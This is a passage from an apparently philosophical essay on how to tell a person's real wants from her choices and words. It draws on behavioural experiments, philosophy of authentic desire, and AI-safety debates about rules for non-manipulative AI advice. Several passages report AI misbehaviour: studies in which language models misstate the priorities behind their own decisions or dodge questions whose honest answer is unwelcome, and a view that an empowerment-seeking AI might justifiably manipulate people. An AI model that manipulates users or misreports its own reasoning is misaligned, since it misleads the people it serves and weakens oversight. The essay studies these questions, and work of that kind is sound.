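The first term in each formula covers the items she wants to see. The second covers those she keeps watching because of system 1, after she would have stopped under system 2 alone. She also uses system 2 to decide whether to visit at all, and stays away if she expects the visit to make her worse off.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants to see five items on average. The platform then makes its content more compulsive without making it any better:

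| Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Items seen | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured its success by the number of items seen would aim for ten, where its user gets nothing out of her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only the compulsiveness of the content changes. If the platform goes slightly past ten, she suddenly quits, even though her use had been rising until then.

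The platform could also have lengthened her visits by holding her interest. With nothing to hook system 1 and q at 0.875, she would still see eight items on average, but her satisfaction would be 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell these cases apart from the length of her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the failure comes from faulty inference, not greed. They also don't claim that all gripping content is bad. If the more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, use and satisfaction can rise together for a while before they diverge.

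The result depends on counting only system 2's satisfaction as the user's. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they adopt the long-run self's point of view and treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. That assumption is reasonable for someone halfway through a bowl of chips, but it is the kind Infante and colleagues criticise, and the mathematics does not support it. A user whose thoughtful side wanted only to work, but who was glad of the distraction, would be a counterexample.

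The model also fits some gamblers better than others. It fits a man who goes to the casino for an hour and stays until three in the morning, but not the first Mara, whose trouble starts before she leaves the house. Since system 2 decides whether to visit, her trip to the casino would count in the model as evidence that her thoughtful side expects to enjoy the evening on balance.

### Defending a choice one did not make

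If choices are poor evidence of what people want, one alternative is to ask them what they want and why. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested how well people can explain a very simple choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face in each pair was more attractive, and had each person explain six of their choices. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

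In the 354 trials with a switch, people noticed it at once only 46 times, or 13 per cent. Including the cases that emerged only in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Both figures are a little high, because anyone who caught one switch became suspicious and watched for others. People who could take as long as they liked noticed somewhat more often, but switches between very different faces were no easier to notice than switches between similar ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

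Most people explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, found those explanations as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness".

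Later experiments extended the finding to taste and smell. People sampled pairs of jams or teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters then secretly swapped the contents of the containers and asked people to sample their favourite again and explain the choice. The tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

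Johansson and colleagues' experiment establishes that confidence and detail are not good signs of an explanation's accuracy, since the false explanations were just as confident and detailed. It doesn't establish the radical interpretation they mention, on which people usually make up their reasons and a truthful explanation is the exception. A person who gives a false explanation when tricked can still give a sincere and accurate one in ordinary conditions.

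Choosing between photographs of strangers is also very different from having a gambling habit. Nothing depended on which photograph people preferred, and they had only just seen it. The results cast more doubt on Mara's account of why she went out last night than on her statement that she wants to stop. She has repeated that statement to her friends, and it isn't an explanation of any particular choice.

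### Instructions against examples

People find it hard to describe their preferences even when no one is tricking them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf. Each person then made 13 further choices, which the AI system had to predict. It was right 74 per cent of the time when it had the person's earlier choices, 71 per cent when it had the written instructions, and 65 per cent when it had no information about the person.

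Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were, on average, as useful as everything the person wrote. The problem was mostly how people wrote their instructions, since accuracy rose to 73 per cent when an AI system wrote them instead after looking at the person's choices. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom the method made a difference, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

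The gap between 74 and 71 per cent is small, and the test favours choices because it measures success by how well the AI system predicts further choices. If someone wrote that she wanted to avoid risk and then took a risk she regretted, the experiment would count her instructions as a failure. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people are impatient or want to make a good impression, it may be unclear which preferences are the true ones. Mara's case is like this, and her helper can't use their results to decide whether to follow her words or her record.

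### What language models report and what they choose

Researchers have recently made the same comparison for language models. This is useful in practice because a doctor who relies on a model's advice would like to know how it weighs one kind of error against another, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask it.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models descriptions of patients. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers used the estimates and decisions to infer what penalties the model seemed to assign to false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals.

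For example, suppose the probability of disease is 0.2, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing the disease has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so deferring is best. If the loss for a missed illness is only 2, ruling out the disease has an expected loss of 0.4 and becomes the best decision. A model that rules out the disease in such cases is therefore acting as if the loss from a missed illness were fairly small, whatever it reports.

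The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. They then checked how often its decisions were the best ones given each set of costs:

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
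| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

When reporting their costs, the models usually exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't accurately describe the priorities behind their decisions. The gap may be overstated, because the researchers appear to have tested the inferred costs on the same decisions they inferred them from, which gives the last column an advantage. Some models also deferred in almost every case, and it is easy to find costs that fit such uniform behaviour. Yamin and colleagues stress that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

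The inferred costs were not stable either. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to its instructions, it became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. All of the decisions by GPT-5 with high reasoning then fitted a single set of costs, but this set differed from the one that fitted its earlier decisions. Because the estimate was the model's own, the change resembles that of the café customer who switches dishes when the menu describes the same burger differently.

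A broader comparison suggests that models' self-reports are weak evidence of their other habits too. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about tendencies such as refusing too readily, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the people's ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was highest, at 0.40, for how long-winded the models were.

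### Allowing "it depends"

Words and choices may disagree partly because the questions force an answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 language models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

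When Mahajan and colleagues allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, many models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. So the same models can look fairly consistent or wholly inconsistent depending on which answers are permitted. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure indecision instead of discarding it. They also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, but this did not reliably make its choices match the ranking and often made the match worse.

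The dilemmas were also hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that a model's answer to a hypothetical case does not reveal a preference in the economist's sense, because the answer has no consequences. They were criticizing an earlier comparison, *Alignment Revisited* (2025), but the objection applies here too. In their own tests, 20 models had to carry out whichever task they picked, and all 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models about this tendency, so the tests don't show whether the models' reports would have matched their choices.

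Forced answers can also mislead when the agent is a person. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model someone who has several priorities and regards each as authoritative. Making her choose whenever they conflict may distort her answers and hide what she cares about. In the model, letting her say she is undecided can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn her preferences.

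This might describe the first Mara better than either answer her helper has considered. Perhaps she wants the excitement of the casino and also wants to be free of it, and has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other. In that case her words and her choices each reflect part of what she wants, and there is no hidden ranking that one of them gets right. Her helper would still have to decide where to drive her, but he could no longer justify the decision by saying he had discovered what she really wanted.

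The Mara with the implanted wish has no such conflict, because she chooses the casino in both the morning and the evening and says she wants to go. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks the casino above home if we count only her choices since the implantation. If we also count the earlier evenings, when she stayed at home, the rule gives no ranking, and someone has to decide whether those choices still reflect what she wants.

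## What makes a desire a person's own?

In every version of the example, Mara's desire to go to the casino is her own in the sense that she is the one who has it. Even the unwilling addict's craving is his own in this sense. Philosophers who ask whether a desire is a person's own mean ownership in a stronger sense, which doesn't apply to the addict's craving.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

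Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, while wanting never to act on it. He has a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Roughly, Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her.

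The first Mara has two conflicting desires and wants to act on the desire to stay at home, so that desire is her own and the wish to gamble is not. Frankfurt contrasts people like her with "wantons", who have no second-order volitions. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be too. A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

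The second Mara doesn't object to the wish that a stranger implanted, but that is not quite the same as wanting it to move her. Frankfurt allows second-order volitions to be spontaneous and unreflective, though, so if she would say, when asked, that she was glad to be a keen gambler, her wish meets the condition. Frankfurt accepts results of this kind. He describes a willing addict who is delighted with his addiction and would revive it if it faded, and holds that this man takes the drug of his own free will. In a footnote he adds that someone else may have deliberately made the man an addict. Both could then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for a light going on if either switch would have been enough.

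### Why should the higher desire have authority?

A second-order volition is itself a desire, so a person could be indifferent to it or wish she didn't have it. Suppose the first Mara's wish to be free of gambling is left over from a strict upbringing that she now finds priggish. If that wish needs the approval of a third-order desire before it can count as her own, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end. If it doesn't need approval, it is unclear why the wish to gamble did. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) concludes that adding second-order volitions to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

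Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want this. Watson finds this reply arbitrary if it means only that the man refuses to consider any further higher-order desires. If the commitment is what matters, the explanation doesn't need higher-order desires, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and they usually ask what is worth doing rather than which desire should move them.

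This objection seems right. In later work, Frankfurt relied less on levels of desire and held that a desire is a person's own if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is the absence of an attitude, not another attitude. But a gambler who has given up trying to stop may also have no inclination to change his desire to gamble.

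### Values and plans

On Watson's own account, a desire is a person's own if it accords with what she values. He distinguishes her valuational system, which together with her factual beliefs produces her judgments about what is best to do, from her motivational system, which moves her to act. A person can therefore want to do something she sees no good in, as when a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. A person can also want something she values less than the alternative, as the first Mara does if she sees some value in an evening at the casino but more in an evening at home.

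Watson argues that values have authority because nobody can stand back from all of them at once. A person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and without any values she would have no standpoint from which to judge. This explains why Mara must have some values, but not how to tell which values are hers. Watson admits that guilt about divorce may come from upbringing alone and survive in someone who no longer thinks divorce wrong. He also describes desires that affect a person's judgement only while they last, as Mara's might if she thinks gambling worthwhile only at seven in the evening. He proposes that her values are the principles and ends she would set out in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", but an observer then needs to recognise such a moment.

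Watson himself later raised another difficulty, that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't think best. A woman who simply likes to gamble may believe she would do better to spend her evenings learning Italian, but gamble anyway without feeling that an alien force is moving her.

Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions settle what to do, uses a person's standing plans to explain what makes a desire her own. In the essays in *Structures of Agency*, he gives a central role to policies that people form about their own deliberation, such as never treating anger as a reason to send a letter. On this view, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as a reason when she decides what to do. The first Mara may have a policy of giving her craving no weight, while the second arranges her week around the casino.

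Bratman argues that plans and policies have authority because they tie a person's life together over time. On one view of personal identity, such ties help make her the same person from year to year. But a policy can do this even if she resents it. A woman whose policy has always been to put her brother's wishes first may find it humiliating and still follow it. Bratman can require that a policy not conflict with her other policies, but this may not rule out her case, since she can resent the policy without having adopted another against it.

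The condition also suits some lives better than others. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, points out that planning works where other people's plans are stable and there is money to cover surprises. It fails for someone so poor that every small expense upsets her plans, or for someone living in a failed state. Such people may do better by noticing how things are going and adjusting. Millgram uses "agency" to mean staying on course despite disturbances, so he isn't offering a test of whether a desire is a person's own. Still, if a woman in a failed state has few lasting policies, it would be strange to conclude that few of her desires are her own.

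### When the endorsement is implanted too

All three conditions concern the present state of a person's mind, which a thorough enough manipulator could also arrange. Suppose the stranger who gave the second Mara her wish to gamble also made her glad to have it, convinced her that gambling is a fine way to spend a life, and gave her a policy of keeping her evenings free for it. She would then meet Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's conditions.

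Their defenders can accept this. They may say that Mara has become someone to whom gambling matters, and that how she became that person is a separate question. After all, many people hold convictions they got from a charismatic teacher at sixteen, and nobody thinks they must give them up for that reason.

Alfred Mele's best-known example makes the reply harder to accept. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann became devoted to her work in the usual way. Beth is just as talented but more easygoing, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to work, reflects on this and approves. Her mind now has the same structure as Ann's, yet Mele thinks that only Ann governs herself in this respect, because Beth can't shed her new values, and the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life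 without her having arranged it. The second Mara's wish fails the same test if she is equally unable to shed it.

John Christman's historical condition asks instead whether the person would have accepted the process. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, sets out the version from 1993:

1. She did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had been aware of it.
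2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that limits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.
4. She is minimally rational about the desire now, with no manifest conflict of desires that significantly affects her behaviour.

The first Mara fails the fourth requirement because she is in open conflict with herself. The second Mara probably fails the first requirement, but that depends on what she was like before. If she disapproved of gambling, she would have resisted, but if she had always been curious about casinos, she might have let the stranger go ahead. In that case, her wish could pass Christman's test but fail Mele's.

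### Causes nobody chose

A desire can be a person's own even if something outside her control produced it. Otherwise, few if any desires would qualify. Colburn gives the example of hearing Handel and wanting to hear more. The music causes the desire, and a friend may have lent the recording in the hope that it would, but there is nothing wrong with the resulting desire. People also don't have to be aware of a desire forming for it to be their own. Someone may wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis and have no idea why.

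Mele and Christman can accept this, because neither requires a person to have chosen the causes of her desires. Their difficulty is that when we say the earlier Mara would have resisted, we rely on the values she had then, and those had causes too. If a cult had implanted them, her resistance would be poor evidence of what was really hers. Checking each set of values against an earlier one leads back to infancy, when she had no values to resist with and hardly any capacities to bypass. The regress therefore reappears, this time through earlier sets of values instead of higher orders of desire.

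One reply is that early influences can build a child's capacities without bypassing them, so that she gradually becomes able to accept or reject other influences. This is plausible, but it needs an account of which influences do that. Christman later shifted the question from whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire to whether she would feel alienated from it if she now reflected on its history. This helps with a woman who fought her piano lessons at eight and is grateful for them at thirty. But it also revives the problem of manipulation, because a manipulator could make Mara grateful too.

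### Explanations that must stay hidden

Colburn thinks historical theories don't explain why a desire's history should matter. He argues that it matters when it leaves a person unable to see why she wants what she wants. He calls an explanation of her preference "covert" if it consists of facts that she doesn't believe and that couldn't explain the preference if she did. A preference is authentic if it has no covert explanation.

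Colburn illustrates covert explanation with the story, since exposed as a hoax, of a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. If a filmgoer later learns what made her want ice cream, she may stop wanting it. She may find that she has other reasons to want it, which now explain her desire instead. Or she may be stuck with a craving that she now rejects. Colburn counts the flashes as a covert explanation because, once she knows about them, they can no longer explain a desire that she accepts.

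Whether the second Mara's wish is authentic depends on how the implant works. If the stranger made her incapable of believing the truth about it, the explanation for her wish is covert and the wish is inauthentic. But if he merely did not tell her, and she would be unbothered by the truth and still go to the casino, the explanation does not have to stay hidden. Her wish is then authentic, even though it was implanted. Colburn similarly concedes that subliminal messages need not make the resulting preferences inauthentic in some unusual people.

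Now suppose the explanation would horrify her, but she would be unable to stop going to the casino. She could then believe the explanation and still have the desire, so the desire seems to pass the test. Colburn avoids this result by treating the craving she rejects as a different desire from the innocent one she had before. The definition therefore needs a rule for when a desire has stayed the same, and that rule can't be based on her trips to the casino, because those haven't changed.

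The first Mara presents the opposite problem. If she knows exactly why she gambles, nothing about her craving is covert, so it is authentic on this definition alone. Colburn discusses a reluctant smoker and considers excluding desires that a person openly rejects, but that would add a condition much like Frankfurt's.

### What she would want if she knew everything

On a different approach, whether a desire is Mara's own depends on what she would want after ideal reflection, not on her present approval or her past. In the usual version, a desire has authority if she would keep it once she was fully informed, had appreciated the information vividly and had reasoned without error. This works well for desires that rest on mistakes. If Mara gambles because she believes the roulette wheel is due to favour her, learning some probability should remove her desire to gamble.

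It is less clear that full information has a single effect. Suppose her desire to gamble has a strength of 4 and her desire to stay at home a strength of 5. Studying her losses halves the first, and vividly recalling her best night at the tables adds 4 to it. These numbers are invented, but the order matters:

| Order of reflection | Desire to gamble | Desire to stay at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
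| Losses, then best night | 4 → 2 → 6 | 5 | She prefers to gamble |
| Best night, then losses | 4 → 8 → 4 | 5 | She prefers to stay at home |

Both routes give Mara the same information. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised related objections. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and someone who has lived one life may no longer be able to appreciate another as a newcomer would. Learning all the facts might also change Mara so much that her informed self's wishes would have little to do with her.

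A defender could count only the desires that survive every order of reflection. That resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices and has the same drawback, since in the example it would not rank either evening above the other. Otherwise someone has to choose the best order, and choosing "the order in which Mara would see things most clearly" requires a standard of clarity. David Enoch asks why we should idealise at all. Checking a colour in good light makes sense if the thing already has a colour, but if Mara's reflection is supposed to create the fact about what she really wants, there is no prior fact for good conditions to reveal.

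It may be safer not to treat any result of reflection as final. *Human wanting* (tsvibt, 2023), an essay on aligning AI with human wishes, describes human wanting as provisional and often not explicit, and argues that an AI system serving it must therefore stay open to correction. That is sensible advice for a helper, but he can't tell from it which of Mara's present desires is her own.

### Does a good life depend on authentic desires?

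Colburn thinks we need the idea of authenticity to say which preferences make a person's life go better when she satisfies them. He gives the example of a woman who responds to sexism at work by ceasing to want the top job. She gets what she now wants, but we can still ask whether her life would have gone better with her old ambition.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her desires, and he is inclined to count nearly all of them. He rejects limiting them to idealised, second-order or autonomous desires. He thinks the only distinction that matters is between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn gives the example of a man with a compulsion to turn on every radio he sees. On Heathwood's view, the man does not benefit from turning them on if the prospect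 doesn't appeal to him.

Heathwood applies this to a case from Derek Parfit that resembles Mara's, except that there is no secret. Someone injects you with a drug, and every morning from then on you strongly want another injection. The drug is harmless and always available, and taking it is neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit thought it implausible that this would benefit you. Heathwood agrees if you merely feel driven to take it. But he thinks you would benefit if the drug really appealed to you each morning, even if you wished you weren't addicted, much as you would if a friend introduced you to a new food or hobby that you came to love.

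On this view, the second Mara benefits from an evening at the casino that she truly enjoys, leaving aside the money. The first may benefit too, unless she goes without any enthusiasm. Heathwood can also say that sexism harmed the woman at work if her old ambition would have brought her more satisfaction over a lifetime. This doesn't require calling her present wishes inauthentic. The reply fails if her reduced ambitions give her just as much satisfaction, which is where Colburn's case is strongest.

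Heathwood's argument makes authenticity less important to welfare, but it doesn't show that the second Mara is self-governing. A stranger could improve someone's life by giving her a love of opera and still have made a decision that was hers to make.

### Is the true self the good self?

Colburn doubts that authentic desires can be defined as those that belong to a person's "true self", though people often talk as if everyone had one. If the true self just consists of a person's authentic desires, the definition is circular, and if it is something prior to them, we need to know what it is and how to find it. Psychologists have studied how people use the idea without themselves assuming that a true self exists.

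*Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) reports three studies in which people read about others whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. People were more likely to see the true self in changes they considered morally good than in ones they considered bad. The second study used behaviour that liberals and conservatives judge differently, and readers' own values influenced where they saw the true self. The third varied whether a belief or a feeling lay behind the behaviour. The tendency to see the true self in good behaviour persisted in both cases, so people weren't simply identifying the true self with reason or with emotion.

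In five follow-up experiments in 2015, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe found that beliefs about a good true self helped explain why moral judgements affect what people say about someone's values, happiness and weakness of will. In 2018, De Freitas and colleagues found the same belief in a good true self among Americans with a low opinion of humanity, and to a similar degree in samples from the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

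A friend who disapproves of casinos will therefore tend to think that the real Mara wants to stop. One interpretation is that authenticity is a moral notion, so that calling a desire someone's own partly means approving of it. The findings give this some support, since a pattern that appears in four countries and among misanthropes looks more like part of the concept than a mistake. The other interpretation is that people are trying to answer a question about Mara's psychology and their approval distorts the answer. If people thought they had made a mistake once they saw that their verdicts were driven by approval, that would suggest bias.

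Both interpretations cause problems for someone who wants a definition. If the notion is moral, the definition must include a moral standard, and observers with different morals will disagree about Mara even when they accept the same facts. If the judgements are biased, philosophers should be wary of testing theories against examples of drugs, hypnosis and cults, in which most readers already dislike the desire. A useful check is to replace Mara's wish with an implanted wish to visit lonely hospital patients. Frankfurt's condition gives the same result for both wishes, but readers may judge them differently.

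Mele's example suggests that disapproval of a desire doesn't fully explain why people think it isn't the person's own. Hard work is respectable, yet many readers think the brainwashers took something from Beth. They may still be reacting morally to what the brainwashers did. The experiments also asked about the true self, whereas most of the philosophers' conditions refer to the person's own attitudes, not the observer's. This difference is a reason to keep those conditions, as long as nobody claims that they cover everything people mean by "her true self".

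### Writing the conditions down

A logician could express each theory as a formal condition, given the right inputs:

| Theory | A desire is her own if | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | she wants it to be the desire that moves her | her second-order volitions, and a reason to stop at that level |
| Watson | it favours the option her values rank highest | a ranking by worth, separate from her motives |
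| Bratman | her policies tell her to treat it as a reason | her policies, and a rule for conflicts between them |
| Christman | she would not have resisted its development | a causal model of her past, and a list of what limits reflection |
| Mele | it did not bypass her capacities for control | a causal model that marks those capacities |
| Colburn | she could know its explanation and still have it | the explanation, and a rule for when a desire is the same one |
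| Ideal reflection | it survives every permitted order of reflection | a model of how information changes her, and the permitted orders |

Watson's condition is perhaps the easiest to state in the terms used for Mr Jones. It requires that two utility functions, one for what Mara values and one for what moves her, favour the same option. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any function for her values fits her behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner. Frankfurt's and Bratman's conditions also depend on attitudes that her behaviour does not determine.

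The historical conditions and Colburn's depend more on what would have happened in different circumstances, which a causal model can represent. An experimenter could test Colburn's condition by telling the second Mara what the stranger did and seeing whether she still goes to the casino. If she went but now hated going, the experimenter would have to decide whether this was still the same wish.

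## Can manipulation be defined without authentic desires?

The previous section covered theories of what makes a desire a person's own. We could instead ask what the stranger did when he implanted the second Mara's wish to gamble. If we could define manipulation without first deciding which desires are authentic, we might say that a person governs herself as long as nobody has manipulated her into wanting what she wants.

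The formal accounts of agency do not help if we apply them to Mara alone. This table asks whether each kind can tell her from the woman who simply likes to gamble:

| Account | Tells them apart? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | No | Both women place the same bets, so the same goal predicts them equally well. |
| Causal | No | Both would change their route if the casino moved, so both adapt in the same way. |
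| Power-based | No | Both could stay at home if they chose to, so both have one bit of power. |
| Intention-based | No | For both, the casino is the best option, so both go there intentionally. |

Adding the stranger's decision to the causal model would not help, because the daughter also got her love of music from another person, the mother who taught her the violin.

Power-based accounts may even favour manipulation. Jacob Cannell, who has proposed human empowerment as a goal for AI systems, accepts that manipulating people might be the best way for such a system to increase their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to AI safety faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

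Cannell was responding to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 review by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes wants a rule that would let an AI system advise people without manipulating them, and he finds a problem with every rule he considers.

### If the adviser had done nothing

In 2024 Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values after an adviser has acted with the values she would have had if the adviser had done nothing. The adviser scores worse the more the two differ. The stranger scores badly under this rule, since Mara would not have wanted to gamble if he had done nothing. The rule needs no theory of authentic desire, because it protects whatever values she would have had anyway.

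Harms measures the similarity of the two sets of possible values on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Suppose a woman who has just discovered casinos has a 50 per cent chance of coming to love gambling for its own sake. If a casino host flatters her, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If a friend instead tells her, truthfully, how gambling ruined his father, it falls to 10 per cent. If we measure similarity by how far the probabilities overlap, both score 0.6 (0.5 + 0.1 for the host, 0.1 + 0.5 for the friend), so the rule penalises them equally.

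Harms admits that his rule would discourage an adviser even from discussing the history of philosophy, and says he doesn't know a better one. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that facts often change only a person's plans. When he learned that an accident had closed his road home, he took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. His rule would let an adviser tell him that a shop was closed, but not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

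The reply exempts a lot of ordinary advice from counting as manipulation, but not the friend's story about his father, which many people would be glad to have heard. It also requires the observer to separate a person's basic values from her plans for satisfying them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the observer can't do this from her behaviour alone.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a system that people use every day. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what would happen without a video site's recommender. The site could show videos at random or in order of date, or people could use a rival's recommender or no site at all. Each gives a different baseline. People's views also drift without any recommender, perhaps toward extremes, and using that drift as the baseline implies it is acceptable.

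The rule can even prevent an adviser from protecting someone. If Mara's friend does nothing, the stranger will make her want to gamble, so under the rule, stopping him would count as changing her values. To fix this, Harms proposes comparing the adviser's action with a brief pause instead of permanent inaction. He has since withdrawn the larger formula that contained this rule, but for a different reason, a flaw in how it measured power.

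### What she would conclude in the end

Byrnes also considers comparing the adviser's influence with what the person would conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. On this test, an adviser manipulates her if he pushes her away from that conclusion and counsels her if he moves her toward it. The test works well for mistakes about roulette, since an adviser who corrects them leads her to a conclusion she would have reached anyway.

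Byrnes doubts that unlimited reflection has a definite result. A person might go mad, or reach conclusions that the rest of us would dislike. The result might also depend on the order in which Mara considers the facts, as it did in the theories of ideal reflection in the previous section.

The rule also ignores how the adviser influences her. Suppose Mara would eventually decide to stop gambling, and a friend falsely tells her that the casino has closed down. He is moving her toward a conclusion she would reach herself, so his lie counts as counsel under the rule. Forbidding lies would help, but true statements can mislead too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes.

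A commenter on Byrnes's review describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that does not depend on a single path of reflection. The adviser imagines the future person who would result from each action he could take, and takes an action only if these future people collectively approve of it. Suppose the stranger could implant the wish, talk to Mara about gambling, or leave her alone. The Mara with the implant would approve of it, but the other two probably would not, so the implant would lose by two votes to one.

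The proposal doesn't require us to decide which Mara has authentic desires, but it needs a way to weight the Maras' votes. If the stranger has ten methods of implanting the wish and each counts as a separate action, the Maras with implants win by ten votes to two. The commenter acknowledges this kind of difficulty. The proposal also lets us ignore future selves produced by plainly unacceptable processes. That seems sensible, but manipulation is presumably one of those processes, so we would need to be able to recognise it before applying the proposal.

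### An adviser with no stake in the answer

Under another rule, an adviser may provide relevant information but may not aim at any particular resulting desire. The stranger breaks this rule because he wanted Mara to gamble. A librarian follows the rule if he finds Mara a book about casinos and doesn't mind whether she wants to gamble after reading it.

The formal accounts are more useful here because an observer can apply them to the adviser. Following Kenton and colleagues, the observer could check whether the adviser would behave differently if his words stopped having the same effect. The casino host tries free drinks when flattery fails, whereas the librarian has no reason to try anything else. This test doesn't require knowing which of Mara's desires are her own.

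Byrnes thinks the rule fits people's intuitions well, but he rejects it because of how it would affect teaching. A good teacher notices when a pupil is confused and keeps trying new explanations until she understands. The teacher is trying to change her beliefs, which will affect what she wants. Byrnes hopes that advanced AI systems will discover important and unfamiliar truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that a system could do this without caring whether anyone understood.

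One commenter replies that the adviser could aim for the person to understand the evidence, but not to accept a conclusion. A doctor who follows this rule will explain an operation again if the patient has misunderstood the risks, but will stop once she understands them, even if she still refuses. This seems to me the most promising repair, although an adviser also chooses what to explain. If the doctor makes sure the patient understands ten arguments for the operation but never mentions the one against it, he can steer her without pressing any conclusion on her.

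Another commenter suggests asking how much the outcome depends on the person. A system designed to make everyone love pink ponies will tailor its arguments to each listener, but we can predict that all the listeners will end up loving ponies without knowing anything about who they are. If the system gives honest counsel, we need to know what someone is like to predict what she will decide.

The commenter acknowledges that good advice can lead different people to the same answer. The test can also miss manipulation. Suppose a website discovers each visitor's weakness and sells alcohol to one and bets to another. What visitors end up wanting depends heavily on who they are, so the website passes the test even though it is manipulating them. To count this as manipulation, we would have to say that a person's weaknesses should not determine the outcome in the way her values may, which is close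 to asking which of her desires are her own.

### Predictable ends and unpredictable means

A brainwashed but ingenious paperclip maker counted as an agent under the definition of Vingean agency. The concept is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Demski (2022), in *Vingean Agency*, imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict her actions in detail, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as any plan he could think of. He therefore understands her purely as someone pursuing those goals.

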